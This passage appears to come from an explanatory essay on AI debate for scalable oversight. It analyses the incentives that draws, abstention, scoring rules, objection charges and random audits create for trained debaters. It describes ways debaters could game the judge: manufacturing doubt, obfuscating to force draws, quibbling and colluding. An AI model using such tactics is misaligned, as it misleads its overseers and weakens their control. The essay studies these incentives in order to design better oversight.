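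The rule also works when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose shipping an unsafe change causes a loss of 7 units and blocking a safe one causes a loss of 3, which gave the 70% threshold in the earlier examples. The judge can also refer the change to an engineer who always decides correctly but whose time counts as a loss of 1 unit. If the judge thinks the change is safe with probability *p*, the average loss is 7(1 − *p*) from shipping and 3*p* from blocking. The judge should ship when *p* is about 86% or above, block when it is 33% or below, and refer the change to the engineer in between.

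The critic can now use a weaker objection to keep a change from shipping immediately. If the judge starts out 95% sure that the change is safe, the critic needs an objection that the judge considers a little over three times as likely for an unsafe change as for a safe one, instead of eight times. But the critic achieves less, because the engineer will approve the change if it is safe.

### What a draw is worth

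In training, an abstention also has to pay the debaters something. Suppose a win pays 1, a loss pays 0 and a draw pays 0.5. A debater with a 10% chance of winning a settled debate earns 0.1 on average if the judge settles it and 0.5 if it can force a draw. More generally, if a draw pays *v* and the debater would win a settled debate with probability *w*, doubt pays whenever

*v* > *w*.

Trying to force a draw may irritate the judge. But even if a failed attempt cut this debater's chance of winning from 10% to 5%, trying would be worthwhile if it worked more than 11% of the time.

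Counting a draw as half a win gives the critic less reason to raise doubt than a "do not ship" rule does. Under that rule, the critic scores as much for leaving the question open as for proving a bug. If an open question counts as a draw, a critic with a 70% chance of proving the bug should try to prove it. But draws give whichever debater is behind a reason to raise doubt, including the proposer of an unsafe change. That proposer gained nothing from an open question under the "do not ship" rule, but can now get half a win by submitting forty pages about lock timing that leave the judge unsure.

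Draws also reduce how much the proposer learns. If right answers win 90% of settled debates and wrong ones win 10%, right answers earn 0.8 more on average. If 60% of debates end in draws, whether the answer is right or wrong, the difference shrinks to 0.32. The score for a draw doesn't affect this difference, because it adds the same amount to both averages, but it does determine how hard the debaters try to get a draw.

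A designer could therefore give both sides zero reward for a draw. The debater with a 10% chance of winning would then prefer a settled debate. But a debater with no chance gets zero either way, so training gives it no reason to stop obstructing. If its honest opponent would win 90% of settled debates and half of those debates become draws, the honest debater's average reward falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The honest debater may then learn to avoid correct answers that are hard to defend.

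Giving no points for draws also makes the debate no longer zero-sum. The two debaters together get 1 point from any verdict and 0 from a draw, so they share an interest in producing a verdict, right or wrong. They could both gain by taking turns giving in. Penalizing only the debater who caused the draw would avoid this, but the judge would have to know which one did. If the critic raises the expiring lock and nobody can test it, the critic may be obstructing or the proposer may have produced something untestable.

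Kovařík and Carey's mathematical framework allows for a judge who ignores suspicious or uninformative debates. In training, the designer could do this by discarding them. The Qwen experiment compared each attempt with the average for its group. With that method, discarding drawn debates and leaving them out of the average would neither reward nor punish obstruction. The proposer would learn nothing about the questions that are hardest to settle, and a critic that had already learned to obstruct would not be trained to stop.

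### Somebody still has to act

If the judge abstains, the team must still decide whether to ship the payment change. Not shipping it has the same effect as a ruling for the critic, and shipping it has the same effect as a ruling for the proposer. Sending the change to a human reviewer postpones the choice, but this only works if there are enough reviewers. A team that can review ten changes a week would need six weeks to review 60 abstentions, and no change would ship while it waited for review.

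Abstention does at least keep the record accurate, because nobody can later mistake "undecided" for "unsafe".

### How judges have used the option

Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary debates at DeepMind, and the results were similar to training without a critic, or worse. Their one sentence on these trials does not give the value of a draw or how often debates ended in one, so readers cannot tell whether the debaters were seeking draws. The same sentence covers trials with critics that did not learn. From both sets of trials, they conclude that the critic must train alongside the proposer, but the trials with fixed critics support that conclusion more directly than the trials with draws.

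The judge in the Qwen experiment could give a third verdict, but it still rejected more and more correct solutions. The researchers were unsure whether they had defined the three verdicts correctly and thought different definitions might reduce the problem. Clearer definitions may help, but a judge persuaded by a harsh critic is confident in its verdict and so has no reason to abstain.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether AI models abstain when they should, by mixing questions they should decline to answer with ordinary ones. When models abstained, they were usually right to do so, but they answered many questions they should have declined. More accurate models were no better at abstaining. A designer therefore cannot assume that a stronger judge will abstain more reliably.

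The designer, rather than the judge, can decide how much uncertainty is too much for a ruling. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, had small AI models judge whether answers to factual questions were correct. They measured each judge's uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to its possible verdicts. Using 1,000 questions with known answers, they found how much uncertainty they could allow while keeping the share of wrong rulings below a chosen limit. A judge that was too uncertain searched the web and tried again, then abstained if it was still too uncertain.

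The average error rate stayed within the limit in every combination of judge, answering model and question set. The price was abstention, as the results for one judge, Qwen3-14B, show:

| Highest error rate allowed | Share of answers judged, TriviaQA (easier) | Share of answers judged, HotpotQA (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 15% | 98% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% |

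Searching the web let judges rule on far more answers. With a 20% limit, another judge, Qwen3-8B, ruled on 7% of the answers in a third question set without searching and 82% with it. But in 14% to 29% of cases, the search results made a judge less certain. Badshah and colleagues flagged the cases left undecided for human review but did not carry out that review, so the experiment does not show what default a software team should use for them.

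The method assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the limits. Badshah and colleagues tested this by repeating the searches three months later. Many of the pages had changed, but the error rate stayed within the limits. However, no one had changed those pages to mislead the judge. A critic in training keeps looking for arguments that make the judge confidently wrong, and each one it finds makes the old limits less reliable.

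That experiment had no debaters. Apart from the brief trials at DeepMind and the Qwen experiment, no work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained debaters before a judge who could abstain. It is still unknown whether such debaters would learn to seek abstentions, as the arithmetic suggests.

### Scoring stated probabilities

A debater who must win or lose has no incentive to admit that its answer is only probably right. A designer can change this by asking each debater for a probability and scoring its accuracy. Under a proper scoring rule, a debater gets the best average score by stating the probability it believes. One such rule, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the debater gave to the answer that turns out to be true.

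Suppose the proposer says that the payment change is 95% likely to be safe and the critic says 70%. If the change is safe, the proposer wins by

ln(0.95 / 0.70) ≈ 0.31 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the change is unsafe, the critic wins by ln(0.30 / 0.05), or about 1.79 nats. If changes like this one are safe 95% of the time, the critic loses an average of 0.20 nats per debate by exaggerating its doubt. If they are safe only 70% of the time, the proposer loses 0.32 by exaggerating its confidence. Manufactured doubt finally has a price, and honest doubt doesn't.

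However, somebody has to find out whether the change was safe. If nobody can, the designer may be tempted to treat the judge's final belief as the truth. Suppose the critic's vague objection leaves the judge 70% sure that it was safe. If the designer weights the two possible scores by that belief, the critic wins by 0.32 nats because it correctly predicted the doubt it created.

Kovařík and Carey's model similarly rewards debaters by how much closer their answer is to the judge's final belief than their opponent's. In one example, the debaters are asked whether a list contains an odd number of true facts, and both know the answer. But unless one of them has enough turns to reveal every fact, the judge continues to think odd and even are equally likely, so the only optimal answer is a probability of one half, which is wrong. Training on such questions would teach both debaters to claim they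 don't know the answer.

The DeepMind experiment scored by degree too, so a quibble that won a single vote was still worth making. If each of the eight votes had a one in eight chance of going to the critic, the critic would win a majority only about once in 800 debates. Rewarding only the side that wins a majority would remove most of the incentive to quibble over solutions that the judge finds convincing. But when the judge is nearly undecided, the same rule would make doubt more valuable, because a single vote can decide the whole reward. The rule would also need a default for four–four splits.

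Barnes and Christiano turned to scoring rules to address the opposite problem, overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever's number is closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gets 0.02 nats more than the honest one when the claim is true and 5.3 nats less when it is false, so the honest debater does better by about 0.09 nats on average. Barnes and Christiano therefore wanted to train debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

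They also let each debater's answer to one question depend on the answers to earlier ones. An honest debater may know that one of two claims is false but not which. It can give the first claim a 50% chance of being true, and the second a 0% chance if the first is true. This expresses its doubt more precisely than giving each claim 50%, which would allow both to be true.

The judge's opinion still decided the outcome in their debates, but only on a narrow final claim that the judge was supposed to be able to assess. That is a reasonable compromise if a dispute can be narrowed to such a claim. The dispute about the lock narrows to "The lock lasts longer than a retry on a busy day", which is as hard to check as the original question.

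### Charging for failed objections

Since the critic's habit of objecting to everything depends on failed objections being free, the simplest response is to charge for them. Suppose a successful objection pays 1, a failed one costs *c*, and staying silent pays 0. A critic whose objection succeeds with probability *p* earns

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

on average, so it should object only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

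With a charge of 0.25, the critic should object only if it has more than a 20% chance of success. With a charge of 1, it needs more than 50%.

The right charge depends on the judge. The critic in an earlier example won 25% of the time when it objected to a safe change and 90% of the time when it objected to an unsafe one. A charge of 0.25 would not stop it from objecting to safe changes, because the threshold would be only 20%. A charge of 0.5 would raise the threshold to 33% and stop those objections, while objecting to an unsafe change would still earn 0.85 on average. If the judge accepted 60% of objections to safe changes, the charge would have to be above 1.5 to stop them.

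The charge discourages objections that are unlikely to persuade the judge, whether or not they are true. Suppose an honest critic thinks a change has a 40% chance of billing customers twice, but that if it does, the critic has only a 40% chance of being able to show it. The objection then has a 16% chance of succeeding, so a charge of 0.25 keeps the critic quiet, even though the change is only 60% likely to be safe and should not ship under a 70% standard. A bluff with a 30% chance of fooling the judge is still worth making.

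The calculation also assumes that critics can accurately estimate their chances of winning. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) found that AI debaters were overconfident. The clearest cases were debates between two copies of the same model, where each side's chance of winning must be 50%. An overconfident critic would object more often than the charge is meant to allow. This matters most for models that are only told about the charge in their instructions. Training could correct the overconfidence, because a critic that is repeatedly charged gets less reward regardless of how it estimates its chances.

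Another option is to reward the critic for conceding. In the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a debate researcher observes that a critic of a single proposal has no reason to concede unless conceding earns a reward. A reward of 0.2 would deter objections with less than a 20% chance of success, just as a penalty of 0.25 does. But a lazy critic could collect it by conceding on every change, including the unsafe ones, and if it were deducted from the proposer's reward, a proposer with a right answer would lose a fifth of that reward.

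### When the objection itself stays undecided

Charging for failed objections requires someone to decide which ones failed. For the expiring lock, suppose the critic has a 5% chance of proving its point, the proposer has a 5% chance of refuting it, and otherwise nobody can tell. With a charge of 0.25, the critic's average reward depends almost entirely on how the rules treat the undecided cases:

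| An undecided objection counts as | Critic's average reward for raising it |
|---|---|
| Successful | 0.94 |
| Neither successful nor failed | 0.04 |
| Failed | −0.19 |

So the charge also needs a default for undecided objections. If they count as successful, the charge hardly affects an objection that can't be answered. If they count as failed, an honest critic with an untestable worry is charged for raising it. Counting them as neither is gentler on both sides, but the critic still gains slightly from objecting, and the team still has to decide what to do about the lock.

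Existing systems contain such defaults. The debate rules in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* treat unanswered arguments as conceded, which helps a critic who raises more objections than the proposer has time to answer. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), AI debaters attack each other's positions on questions such as whether free will exists. An AI adjudicator scores each attack and each defence, and if the scores are too close, it rules the exchange unresolved. The defender must then add an uncertainty to its stated position, so an attack can make a position less certain without winning the exchange. Nobody trained these debaters to win, so the experiment does not show whether they would learn to make attacks just to force such additions.

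Earlier rules in *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, handle small objections better, because a quibble would not win just by being technically correct. A debater can accept an objection, which then becomes part of the debater's own argument, or challenge it. After a challenge, the next round may be about whether adding the objection makes the claim more accurate and helpful. For example, a proposer could accept the objection that a problem does not say whether its numbers are real or complex, and the judge would then consider whether the answer still holds.

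The expiring lock is harder to handle this way. "The change is safe unless the lock expires early" is more accurate than "The change is safe", so the objection would succeed even if the lock never expires early. Barnes and colleagues set the opposite default for whole arguments. They let an argument stand unless the opponent could show a flaw in it, which left the rules open to obfuscated arguments.

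### Paying to continue

Barnes and Christiano added another kind of score deduction, called "recursion payments", after they found that a dishonest debater could keep a debate from ever reaching a question the judge understood by repeatedly asking the same thing. After each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If only one will, that debater chooses which claim to examine next. If both will, one of them is selected at random to choose. If neither will, the debate ends.

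A debater should request another round only if it would improve its expected score by more than the penalty for requesting it. If the penalty is 0.05, a proposer who could raise its chance of winning from 25% to 65% by answering an objection should request the round, but a critic who expects to gain two percentage points by repeating itself should not.

The debate researcher who commented on concessions recommends these payments to counter critics who save an attack for their last speech, as the Qwen critic did. The proposer could pay for another round and use it to explain what was wrong with the attack. In the same comment, the researcher suggests a rule for free-text debates that each side must present its full case at the start and may add an argument later only in response to something new.

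Recursion payments help less if the default favours the critic. The critic then wins any debate that ends with the question still open, so it has no reason to pay for another round, and the proposer has to pay for every round needed to settle the matter. If the critic raises four objections that each need another round, the proposer pays 0.20 and the critic pays nothing. The designer could make the critic pay for the round that answers its objection, but another round achieves nothing if nobody can test the lock.

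### Checking a random sample later

Both scoring rules and charges work better when someone eventually learns the truth. Finding out the truth in every debate would usually be too expensive and would make the debates unnecessary, but the designer could do it for a random sample. For the payment change, that might mean spending a week replaying recorded traffic on a copy of the shop.

If the designer checks 5% of debates, a penalty has to be large because it is rarely applied. A critic with a 25% chance of blocking a safe change gains 0.25 on average by objecting. If the penalty is 6 whenever a check shows that the critic objected to a safe change, the critic loses 0.05 × 6 = 0.30 on average, so it does better to stay silent.

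Unlike a charge for failing to persuade the judge, this fine depends on the facts. The designer can also pay the critic 6 when a check shows that it objected to an unsafe change. The honest critic who thought there was a 40% chance of double charges, and a 16% chance of proving them, would then expect

0.16 + 0.05 × (0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 6) = 0.10,

so it would speak up. The reward for a true worry no longer depends entirely on being able to prove it during the debate.

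Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind trained a critic to say correctly whether solutions were right by rewarding it for doing so, but they used known answers for every problem. If only 5% of debates were checked, a batch of 500 would contain about 25 checks, each carrying a large reward or penalty, and the critic would learn more slowly and erratically.

The sample also has to be random. If the designer checks only the cases that are easy to check, a critic can learn to raise doubts only about the others. Random selection does not solve this completely, because some checks will not settle the question. A week of replayed traffic, for example, may not include the rare pattern that makes the lock expire. If the designer then counts the change as safe, critics will learn not to mention rare failures. If the designer imposes no fine, they will learn to mention only rare failures.

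### Letting the debaters agree

All these rules keep the contest and try to adjust what a debater gains from doubt. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest with a method borrowed from human mediation. Two AI models, called consultants, first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the premise or step that explains the disagreement, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree, for up to five turns, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

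Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two consultants had initially been right. They used two pairs of consultants, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and two small models as judges. The averages were:

| What the judge had to go on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 19.6% |
| A debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
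| Separate advice from each consultant | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement Resolution did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, consultants and question set. Debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random. But a judge who always took the stronger consultant's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with Disagreement Resolution. That comparison is unfair if nobody knows which consultant is stronger, but it suggests that the discussion added little beyond letting the stronger model win.

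Almost no debates were left unsettled, because the consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on each question set. The judge then adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it was making almost no decisions of its own. This worked well with the weakest judges, but for the GPT-4o and Claude pair, more capable judges did about three percentage points better with debate.

The consultants could agree on a wrong answer. Most of the mistakes were what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which the consultant with the right answer gives it up. Their stated confidence gave little warning, because they tended to report high confidence whether the answer they settled on was right or wrong.

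Jiang and colleagues did not train the consultants and assume that they are honest and follow instructions, so neither consultant has anything to gain from creating doubt. If training rewarded each consultant when the judge chose its original answer, they would be debaters again. If it rewarded both whenever the judge accepted their joint answer, they would do best to agree on whatever the judge was most likely to believe, and neither would have a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

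In the payment dispute, a cooperative critic and proposer would probably soon agree that the crux is whether the lock can expire before a retry finishes on a busy day. This would save the judge from a long argument about server clocks. But if neither can run the test, they can settle the question only if one gives way without new evidence. If neither gives way, the team still has to decide whether to ship an untested change.
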